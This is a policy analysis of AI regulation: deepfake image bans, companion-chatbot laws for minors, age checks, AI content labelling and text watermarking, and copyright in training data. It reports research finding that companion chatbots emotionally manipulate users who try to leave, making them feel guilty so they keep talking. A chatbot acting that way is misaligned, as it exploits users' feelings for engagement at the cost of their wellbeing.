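Any rule against images restricts expression, as EU lawmakers acknowledge in the new regulation. They defend the ban as narrow because it covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people who have not consented, and requires only reasonable safeguards from companies whose products have other purposes. A cartoon of a naked president remains legal, but a photorealistic image is banned even if it is obviously satire. Filters are also likely to block some lawful art and medical images.

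American courts give more protection to speech, but they have generally accepted laws against sharing real intimate photographs without consent. The supreme courts of Illinois and Minnesota upheld such laws in 2019 and 2020, and Minnesota's applied the strictest test American courts use for limits on speech. A defendant could argue that a fake image is different because it reveals nothing private about the person. The counterargument is that it still uses the person's face to humiliate them sexually, which is what the victim objects to.

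Rules on political deepfakes have done worse in court. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content because it restricted too much political speech. The Take It Down Act avoids part of this problem because, when the victim is an adult, it doesn't criminalize publishing images on matters of public concern.

Child abuse images that show no real child are surprisingly hard to ban. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on such computer-generated images, though governments can still prohibit obscene ones. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man accused of keeping obscene AI-made images of children at home, but let charges of making and distributing them go ahead. The judge relied on a 1969 ruling that protects private possession of obscene material. Altered pictures of real children are easier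 to prosecute, because several appeals courts have held that the First Amendment doesn't protect them.

Critics of the Take It Down Act, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, worry more about its 48-hour deadline than about its definition of an illegal image. A platform that wrongly leaves a picture up risks a fine of $50,000, but the Act protects it from lawsuits if it wrongly removes one in good faith. If losing a lawful post costs the platform $1, it saves money by removing anything with more than a one in 50,000 chance of bringing that fine. The removal also harms the person whose post disappears, and the platform doesn't bear that harm, so the rule creates a small externality. Supporters answer that a removal request must include a signature and a statement of good faith, and that a longer deadline would leave victims exposed. Congress could keep the deadline and still reduce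 wrongful removals by giving people a right to contest them, as American copyright law does.

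## What must chatbot makers do for children and people in distress?

A companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend or partner, mostly affects the person who chose to use it, unlike a nudification app, which harms the person in the picture. Governments usually let adults take risks with their own time and feelings, so they need other reasons to intervene.

The harm may be an internality, meaning a harm that people do to themselves without taking it into account. For example, someone lonely may enjoy talking to a chatbot every evening without noticing that he has stopped ringing his friends. Children are worse at judging such risks, and the law already limits what they can agree to. A suicidal crisis also harms the user's family and adds to the demands on health services.

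These reasons don't justify every rule. In 2003 the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed a test they called asymmetric paternalism, under which a good rule greatly helps people who make mistakes and does little harm to everyone else. Telling users that they are talking to software places almost no burden on them, but banning companion chatbots for minors imposes a much larger one, since teenagers who use them sensibly lose them too.

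### Notices and crisis protocols

American states have been the most active lawmakers. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026) found that all 12 laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI system and to have a protocol for noticing suicidal users and referring them to help.

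New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires a notice at the start of a conversation, but no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours after that, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The law covers users of all ages, and the state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

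The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, requires a company to notify users that its chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person might think it is. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always give this notice, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

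Most people who open an app to talk to an AI girlfriend already know that she is software, so a notice telling them this doesn't correct a mistake. Crisis protocols address the danger more directly, but most of the laws don't set a standard for how well the protocols must work. Oregon's law is stricter. Tobey and colleagues note that it requires companies to use clinical expertise in deciding how the chatbot responds when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a hotline number.

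### Limits on time and emotional manipulation

California's second law, known as Adam's Law, regulates how chatbots are designed. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text, which by default limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. The default settings also turn off push notifications and, with some leeway for older teenagers, the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, flattering excessively or discouraging breaks.

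Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Companies must also pay for independent audits from 2029, but those with revenue under $500m are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably covers most makers of specialised companion apps.

When Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, it will remove SB 243's special duties towards minors, but most of the replacements don't start until July 1. For those six months, California's companion chatbot laws apparently won't require break reminders for children.

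New York has passed a second law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 unsafe features that a company may offer only to users it has verified are adults. These features include flattery, claims to be human and the use of personal information that the user revealed more than 12 hours earlier. Each violation can cost $25,000.

*AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026), a memo from the Business Council, a New York business lobby, objected that an earlier draft of the bill would in effect ban minors from useful educational tools. The final law lets minors use a chatbot if the forbidden features are turned off. But the law covers nearly any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive answers, and one of the forbidden features is implying that the chatbot has authority over the user. A tutoring program that calls itself the pupil's teacher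 might break that rule.

### Bans for minors

Connecticut's law comes close to banning companion chatbots for minors. According to Tobey and colleagues, it forbids a company from offering one to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. With any language model, a company would struggle to show that it could not foresee this, however rarely the harm occurs.

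The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would forbid companies to give minors access to AI companions. The bill originally required age checks for every chatbot, but a later amendment narrowed this to companions. The bill defines a companion partly by whether it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, so a general chatbot that responds warmly to a teenager's confidences might count. Companies could also be fined up to $250,000 if they knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that pushes minors towards suicide. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

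The House of Representatives prefers lighter duties. Its KIDS Act, which passed 267 to 117 in June, would require chatbots to tell minors that they are not human, give them crisis hotline details and suggest a break after three hours. *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026) points out that stricter state laws would remain in force. Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Neither bill has become law.

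### Rules outside the United States

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. Mills reports that they ban designs that foster addiction or harmful psychological influence. A draft from December 2025 would also have required a human to take over the conversation when a user talked of suicide, which the American laws do not require.

In Australia, industry codes that the eSafety Commissioner registered in 2025 have applied to chatbots since March 2026. Services whose chatbots can produce sexual material or material that encourages self-harm or disordered eating must keep that material from children, and high-risk services must check users' ages. Penalties can reach A$49.5m.

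Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to AI, unless it is obvious. The Act also bans systems that exploit a person's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. The EU KIDS Act is still a proposal. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office briefed its advisory forum on the proposal in November, and that forum members discussed AI companions as a possible subject for their own work.

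| Law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | In force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 |
| Hawaii's companion law | In force |
| Australia's codes | In force for chatbots since March 2026 |
| China's interim measures | In force since July 2026 |
| EU duty to disclose AI | In force since August 2026 |
| New York's ban on unsafe features | Starts January 1, 2027 |
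| Companion laws in nine other states | Start during 2027 |
| Adam's Law in California | Starts January 1, 2027, but mostly July 1 |
| GUARD Act and KIDS Act in Congress | Bills |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposal |

Regulators have also investigated companion products under older powers. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they measure their chatbots' effects on children and how they make money from engagement. Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent similar demands to four companion companies a month later. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5m in 2025, partly because the app had no working age checks.

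### How age checks work

To meet their duties towards children, chatbot makers need to know which users are children. Age verification takes a person's age from a record, such as a passport or a bank account. Age estimation guesses it, usually from a photograph of the face. Companies can also guess age from a user's behaviour, as OpenAI began to do with ChatGPT in January 2026.

California will rely partly on phones to check users' ages. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operating systems will have to ask for a user's age at account setup and send apps the user's age bracket. This reveals very little to the chatbot company, but the phone accepts whatever age is typed in. For users who come through a web browser, the state's proposed rules reject self-declared ages. A child who gave a false birth year may therefore pass the age check in the app but fail it on the website.

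Facial age estimation makes most of its mistakes near the age limit. In tests that the US standards agency NIST published in 2024, the best program was wrong by 3.1 years on average on one large set of photographs, and programs were usually less accurate for women. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, all aged 16, 20 or 30, and the errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 3.1 years. The company can treat everyone who looks at least 18 as an adult or, more cautiously, only those who look at least 25.

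| Mistake | Users of that age | Mistakes if the cutoff is 18 | Mistakes if the cutoff is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-year-olds treated as adults | 100,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 20-year-olds treated as children | 300,000 | 91,000 | 270,000 |
| 30-year-olds treated as children | 600,000 | 600 | 59,000 |

The higher cutoff identifies nearly all the children, but it also misclassifies more than a third of the adults, about 330,000 people. Those adults must prove their age in another way or use the children's version. Newer programs make smaller errors, but telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old will be hard with any program.

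The usual second check is an identity document, which creates most of the privacy risk. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor. Discord had collected them to settle disputes about age. To limit this risk, New York's new law requires companies to delete the data immediately and to offer at least one method that doesn't need government identification or lets the user stay anonymous to the company. Under Adam's Law, companies can avoid age checks altogether by applying the children's protections to everyone.

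### Do chatbots cause loneliness, dependence or self-harm?

In a four-week experiment in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or by voice, and to talk about personal or other subjects. People who used it more ended the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But the researchers didn't assign how long people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether people would have been better off without one. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, so the results are a poor guide to the effects on a teenager who spends whole evenings with a companion chatbot.

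Other experiments found short-term benefits. Julian De Freitas of Harvard and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and more than watching videos. They measured the effect right after conversations and over a week, so the results don't rule out harm over a year if the conversations gradually replace friendships.

The evidence on manipulative design is stronger. In another study, De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular companion apps reply when users say goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In a randomized experiment, manipulative replies kept people talking for up to 14 times as long after the goodbye as neutral replies did. This finding supports rules against chatbots discouraging breaks, though the experiment measured engagement, not mental health.

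Therapy chatbots have done well under close supervision. A 2025 trial randomly assigned 210 adults to use Therabot, a treatment chatbot built by Dartmouth College researchers, or to join a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores among participants with depression had fallen by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. Staff watched for dangerous conversations, a safeguard that commercial companion chatbots don't usually offer. The trial may also overstate Therabot's effect, because people on a waiting list may improve less when they know they are getting no treatment.

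No experiment has shown whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides, and running one that could would be very hard. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. A one-year trial would need roughly 12 million people in each group to reliably detect a chatbot that raised this rate by a tenth. Lawsuits document individual deaths in detail, but they can't show how many other users a chatbot helped.

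Surveys have the opposite weakness. In a study of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and it could not include anyone who had died or quit the app because it made them feel worse. The KIDS Act, as Bernard describes it, would pay for a four-year study of chatbots and minors' mental health, which could at least follow the same young people over time.

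### Do restrictions take help away?

Critics fear that restrictions will hurt people who have nobody else to talk to. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age verification and blanket bans would cut children off from beneficial tools, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The essay was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies. Parental controls help least when a child's parents are absent or are themselves the problem.

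In a 2025 survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, about 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93% of those found the advice helpful. But advice can feel helpful without improving health, and the survey doesn't show how many of these users had no other help.

The objection is strongest against laws that remove a whole product. Adam's Law still lets children use chatbots and expressly allows chatbots to give them suitable information about abuse, neglect and bullying. But companies must try to stop a chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support. A chatbot also may not try to treat a child's mental health unless it is a regulated medical device, and this would apply even to a product as successful as Therabot.

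Suddenly taking a companion away may itself do harm. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users described something like bereavement, and De Freitas and colleagues found that posts on a Replika forum became more negative and mentioned mental health more often. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s more gradually in November 2025, first limiting them to two hours a day. The GUARD Act would freeze every existing companion account on the day it took effect, until the user proved they were an adult. A 16-year-old would therefore lose both the companion and its crisis protocol overnight.

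## Does labelling AI-generated content work?

Labels on AI-generated content inform people who come across it, such as a voter watching a speech that the candidate never gave, whereas chatbot notices inform people who have chosen to use an AI product. Labels can therefore help the possible victims of an externality protect themselves. But the person who posts a video often decides whether to label it, and someone who wants to deceive viewers has an incentive to leave the label off.

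### Three ways to mark content

A visible label is a caption, symbol or spoken notice that people can see or hear without special software. *AI Watermarking* (2026) reports that Meta puts one on photorealistic images from its own tools and that Snapchat adds a small ghost icon. These labels are easy to understand but can easily be cropped out.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. Under the C2PA standard, named after the coalition of companies that maintains it, a program adds metadata recording how the file was made, along with a cryptographic signature. Other software can then check who signed the record and whether anyone has since changed the file. Cameras can sign real photographs in the same way. The coalition had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*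 (2026). But taking a screenshot or changing the file's format can remove the record, and a missing record proves little because most real photographs don't have one either.

Origin records can also expose people who need to stay anonymous. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary maker secretly gives reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing. Her editing software asked for her name when she installed it, so the file's record might identify her even though she never used AI. Software makers can avoid this by leaving names out, as Anthropic does with the records its Claude models attach to files.

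A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. In a picture, it is a set of changes to the pixels that are too small for people to see. Google designed its SynthID watermark to survive screenshots, resizing and compression. Text has no pixels, so a text watermark has to affect the choice of words.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several would do equally well. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a way to leave a pattern in these choices:

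1. Before each new word, the program uses the previous word to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
2. It raises the model's score for every green word by a fixed amount.
3. The model picks a word as usual, so green words appear more often than they would by chance.
4. A detector that knows the rule recreates the lists and counts the green words. It doesn't need access to the model.

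In one setting, the higher score multiplies a green word's odds by about 7.4. If a green word and a red word would otherwise be equally likely, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. But if the model would otherwise pick a red word 99.9% of the time, it still picks that word 99.3% of the time. "Obama" will therefore nearly always follow "Barack", whichever list it is on.

The detector then calculates how surprising the number of green words would be in human writing:

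z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

T is the number of words in the text, γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and g is the number of green words in the text. The top line is how many more green words the text has than expected by chance, and the bottom line is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation. If half the vocabulary is green, a person writing 200 words would use about 100 green ones, give or take seven. A text with 140 green words has a z of about 5.7, which would happen by chance roughly once in 100 million texts.

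Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged any text with a z above 4. In a test on about 500 passages of 200 tokens each, the detector caught 98.4%. In most of the passages it missed, the model had little choice of words, such as when it repeated memorised text. Short texts are also harder to detect. If 14 of 20 words are green, the share is the same 70% as before, but z is only 1.8, and about one in 17 human-written texts of that length would have at least 14 green words.

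Anthropic now uses a related method for Claude, which it describes in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The method uses a secret key and the preceding words, instead of a random number, to choose between possible next words, so it doesn't favour any list of words. Human raters in a Google DeepMind study of the technique saw no difference in quality between marked and unmarked answers. Light editing will probably leave some of the pattern, but a complete rewrite removes it. A watermark also doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or translated or heavily edited it for a human author.

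### False alarms

Detectors of AI text can raise more false alarms than correct ones when most of the texts they check were written by humans. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts flags 10,000 of every million. The filters that AI companies use against misuse have the same weakness.

A watermark test can do much better. With a threshold of 4, it should wrongly flag only about 30 of the million human texts, assuming that green words turn up in human writing at random. A writer who keeps repeating a green phrase could score too high, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

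Detectors that look for an AI writing style instead of a watermark have a worse record. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford gave seven of them 91 English essays by Chinese students, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% as AI-generated. Newer detectors are better, but a student or job applicant who is wrongly flagged still has little chance of disproving the score. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media platforms' policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when their work is mislabelled as AI-generated.

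### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains who must do what:

| Who | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system that generates sound, pictures, video or text | Mark the output so that software can detect it | Standard editing, source code |
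| Business or public body that publishes a deepfake | Disclose it by the time people first see or hear it | Obvious art and satire need only a discreet notice |
| Business or public body that publishes AI text on matters of public interest | Label the text | Text that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for |
| Private person who posts a deepfake | None | |
| Platform that only hosts other people's content | None under this article | |

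This law's definition of a deepfake covers places and events as well as people, so a news site would have to label a realistic fake picture of a flood. A private person who posts the same picture on a personal account would not have to, unless they regularly earn money from such posts. The picture should still carry hidden marks from the program that made it, which a platform could use to add a label. But the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) only encourage platforms to preserve those marks.

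The maximum fine is €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies, as Jarovsky notes. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but it is less clear whom they should punish when someone removes the marks from a deepfake and it spreads. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) raises the question of whether the platform should be liable for carrying the deepfake or the provider for marks that could be removed.

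Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. PPC Land's *Google signs EU AI code* (2026) describes its main demands on providers:

- Pictures, sound and video must have both signed metadata and a watermark.
- Text longer than 200 tokens must have a watermark, even though detection may be less reliable than for longer texts.
- Providers must offer a detector, free of charge in most cases.
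- By February 2, 2027, they must make it possible to find the right detector for a file without trying each company's in turn.

Fact-checkers currently have to upload a suspicious picture to one company's detector after another, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media. Google is trying to reduce the number of separate systems by sharing its SynthID technology with companies including Apple, ElevenLabs and OpenAI (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). Sharing it would also make Google's technology harder for competitors to avoid.

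The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories in November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor the image company Midjourney was on the list, though Article 50 still applies to them. A company can sign before it has finished the work. In August, OpenAI was still focusing more on images and audio than on text, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

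### Rules in China and California

China requires more of platforms. Its labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on AI-generated text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes, as well as hidden marks in the files. Platforms must check for the hidden marks and warn viewers about suspected AI-generated content. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, which the EU doesn't require of private users.

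In April 2026, China's internet regulator told local authorities to sanction the video editor Jianying, the companion app Maoxiang and the image generator Jimeng AI for failing to meet the labelling rules. All three belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that they received warnings and orders to correct the violations. These are mild penalties for such widely used products, although an order to fix a product may matter more than a small fine. No public study seems to have measured whether fewer people in China are now deceived.

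California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as Article 50, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text*. Providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users must put hidden marks in pictures, video and sound, let users add a visible label and offer a free detector. The Act doesn't cover text. Each violation costs $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation.

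From January 2027, California will also require large platforms to show users the origin data they find in a file, and forbid them from knowingly removing it. The EU's code only encourages platforms to keep this data.

### How often do platforms show labels?

Before these laws took effect, many AI companies didn't mark their output properly. In 2025 Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marks in 38% and visible deepfake labels in 18%. The largest companies' tools now do better. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) found C2PA data in test pictures or videos from Adobe, CapCut, Gemini, Grok, OpenAI and Runway.

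Platforms often fail to tell viewers that content is AI-generated. In 2025 the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled only about 30% of them. That October, The Washington Post uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora, with its origin data intact, to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that it was artificial, in a description that viewers had to open. One video is a very small test, but the result is consistent with Indicator's larger audit. Both tests were done before Article 50 took effect, so they mainly provide a baseline for judging the new rules.

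*When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) notes that many platforms also rely on users to declare whether AI made or changed the files they upload. This reminds honest users who might otherwise forget, but it doesn't stop people who intend to deceive.

Advertisers rarely disclose AI use either. Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software, checked Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands. Its software flagged 3,379 files, one in 11, as containing AI-generated media. Only two of these disclosed it, according to *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026). Some of the flags must be wrong. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of roughly 34,000 files without AI, about 340 flags would be false. Nor does every use of AI in an advertisement require a label, though 70% of the flagged media was made to look real. After correcting for both, the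 compliance rate would still not be high.

A label protects someone only if every step in the labelling process works. Suppose 80% of convincing fakes come from tools that mark their output, platforms label 30% of the marked files, and half of viewers notice the label. Viewers would notice a label in 12% of cases. If platforms labelled every marked file, the figure would rise to 40%, so California's rule for platforms could matter more than better watermarks.

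### Do labels change what people believe?

The Commission tested its "AI" icons on users in several EU countries. People noticed all the designs, and found the ones with words such as "AI generated" clearer. But experiments on whether labels change what people believe have had mixed results.

In experiments published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in America and Britain. People rated headlines as less accurate, and were less willing to share them, when they were labelled as AI-generated. This happened whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of a label calling the headline false. An AI label therefore protects some readers from false stories but also makes them doubt true ones.

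Labels did not significantly change how persuasive AI-written political arguments were in a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford. They gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, telling some that an AI had written the argument, telling others that a human expert had, and giving the rest no label. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the arguments still moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, whatever the label. This doesn't necessarily mean the labels failed, since an argument can be sound no matter who wrote it.

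A fake video may still influence people who know it is fake, even though it is then worthless as evidence. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky ran three experiments with 673 people in total, using deepfake videos of people confessing to crimes or other wrongdoing. Many participants who were warned that the particular video they saw was fake still relied on it when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning.

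Labels can also make people trust whatever has no label. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found this in a 2020 study of fact-checkers' warnings with 1,568 participants. Those who saw no warnings considered sharing 30% of false headlines. Those who saw warnings on some headlines considered sharing 16% of the false ones with a warning, but 36% of the false ones without. If these rates stayed the same however many headlines had warnings, the warnings would reduce overall sharing of false headlines only if they covered at least about a third of them. The rates probably wouldn't stay the same, because people who rarely see a warning have less reason to take its absence as a sign that a headline is true. Later studies of this side effect have had mixed results.

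The closest test of AI labels is a 2025 experiment by Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues with more than 1,300 people in America and the EU. Labelling AI images made the false claims they illustrated less credible, as intended, but it did the same to true claims. When some images had AI labels, participants also found false claims illustrated with human-made pictures more credible. For example, an old photograph of a real riot with a false date needs no AI label, and it may look more trustworthy beside labelled pictures.

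All these experiments measured immediate reactions, mostly to material that participants hadn't chosen. Over several years, people might learn what the labels mean, or stop noticing them if most of what they see has one. Google has warned that too many overlapping labels would make it harder for people to find clear information. Google also has to pay for the labels, which gives it another reason to want fewer of them, but the concern is reasonable. Masnick objects that labelling any use of AI groups deceivers with people who use it because they have a disability or are writing in a second language.

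### Which harms can labels reduce?

Labels are most useful when knowing that something is artificial would change how people act, and when the publisher has a reputation or business to protect. A newspaper, political party or large advertiser can't easily hide from a regulator, and its audience can discount a picture that it admits is artificial. Labels meant to prevent deception would work better if they described what was false, but someone would have to check the content, which software can't do by looking for a watermark.

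Hidden marks can be useful even when ordinary viewers ignore labels. Fact-checkers can use them to identify some fakes quickly. Investigators of child abuse need to know whether a picture shows a real child who may still be in danger. NCMEC's staff have had to identify most AI-generated files themselves because companies rarely labelled them. A mark would speed up that work, but investigators couldn't treat it as proof that no real child was involved, because people also use AI to alter photographs of real children.

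Labelling a fake nude does almost nothing for the woman it depicts, so governments have turned to bans and removal deadlines instead. Labels also don't stop a lawyer from citing an invented case, because the lawyer already knows that a chatbot wrote the brief.

Labels are a weak remedy for telephone fraud that uses cloned voices, because the scammer chooses the software and can pick a model that doesn't mark its output, including an open-weight model with the marking removed. Even if the cloned voice carried a watermark, the person called couldn't hear it. Their phone or phone company would have to check the sound during the call and warn them before they sent the money, which would mean having software listen to private conversations.

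## Must developers pay for the work their models learn from?

Copyright might lead developers to pay the journalists whose work their models learn from, whereas labeling AI-generated articles does not. It gives writers, artists and musicians a property right in their work, so others generally need permission to copy it. Developers copy works to train models on them. If the right covers those copies, developers and creators can bargain over a price, as Coase suggested for other externalities.

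### Who can make a deal?

Bargaining has worked for some large publishers. In 2024 News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, licensed its journalism to OpenAI for a reported $250m over five years. Later that year the book publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per book for a three-year AI licence and kept the same amount for itself. One contract can cover thousands of works, so negotiating it costs little compared with its value.

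Licensing works much less well for a blogger. Suppose a blog is worth $5 to a developer, but finding the owner and agreeing on terms costs $50. There will be no deal, even if the owner would have accepted $1.

Small creators also have little bargaining power. In a lawsuit against Meta, the company's expert said that adding a single book to the training data changed a model's test scores by less than 0.06%. Meta could do without any one book, but a model trained on no books would be much worse, so creators can get a better price by bargaining together. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) mentions a British scheme, still in development, in which a collective body would license the works of many authors and publishers at once.

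### Four possible rules

| Rule | What the developer must do | Where | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | Nothing, within limits | Japan, Singapore | In force since 2019 and 2021 |
| Opt-out | Leave out works whose owners object | EU | In force; the AI Act added duties in August 2025 |
| Permission required | Get a licence first | Britain | Existing law, under review |
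| Compulsory licence | Pay a fee set by the state | India | Proposed in December 2025; apparently not enacted |

Japan lets developers copy works for data analysis unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. Singapore has a similar exception, which contracts can't override. Letting developers use works for free is cheap to administer and helps small developers, but creators receive no payment.

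In the EU, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining (analysing it by computer) unless the owner has reserved that right. For works online, software must be able to read the reservation. Research organisations can mine works for science even if the owner objects. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations and to publish a summary of their training data.

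An opt-out helps people who know about it and can use it. A photographer can put an opt-out on her own website, but not on copies of her pictures that other people have posted. She also can't easily check whether developers obeyed it. Kochetkov points out that the published summary is copyright owners' only routine source of information, though its purpose is to help regulators. None of the 40 legal and policy documents Kochetkov examined creates a general duty to credit authors whose work is used in training.

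In Britain, the exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research. The government proposed an EU-style opt-out in December 2024, but just 3% of respondents to its online consultation supported the idea. In March 2026 it said it no longer had a preferred option. Australia ruled out an exception for text and data mining in October 2025. But *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports growing opposition to an AI copyright proposal there.

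An Indian government committee has proposed letting developers train on any work they have lawfully obtained, with no right for owners to refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of their worldwide revenue to a central body, which would distribute the money. Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, dissented. American law has had a similar compulsory licence for music since 1909, which lets anyone record a song that has already been released, for a fee that the state sets. The European Parliament also wants creators to be paid, but in March 2026 it rejected a flat-fee licence for all training.

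### What American courts have decided

The United States has no specific rule for AI training, so developers rely on fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the work's market. The US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that training is not automatically fair use.

The first major ruling on generative AI came in June 2025, in Bartz v. Anthropic. Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use because the purpose was to produce new text, not to replace the originals. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate websites to build a permanent library, and Alsup held that this was not fair use, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) recounts.

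Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5bn, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books. The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books used to train* (2026) reports that a judge approved the deal in July 2026, by which time authors or publishers had claimed 91% of the books. The judge rejected objections that the payment was too small, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

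The $3,000 is a poor guide to what a training licence is worth. It is four times the $750 minimum that American law generally sets for infringing a registered work. Anthropic paid it because of where the copies came from. Under Alsup's ruling, the company could have legally trained on the same books by buying second-hand copies for a few dollars each. The settlement also left out books whose owners had not registered their copyright in time, so many authors whose work Anthropic had downloaded got nothing.

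Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, found for Meta in a case brought by 13 authors. But he thought training without permission would be illegal in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing works, a theory called market dilution. The authors lost because they presented almost no evidence of dilution. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on the facts before the court.

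The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on material based partly on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. On September 29, 2026, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held for the court that copying 2,243 of these headnotes was not fair use. Ross used them for much the same purpose as Westlaw, advertised itself as an alternative, and won over some of Westlaw's customers. Ross had already closed in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*.

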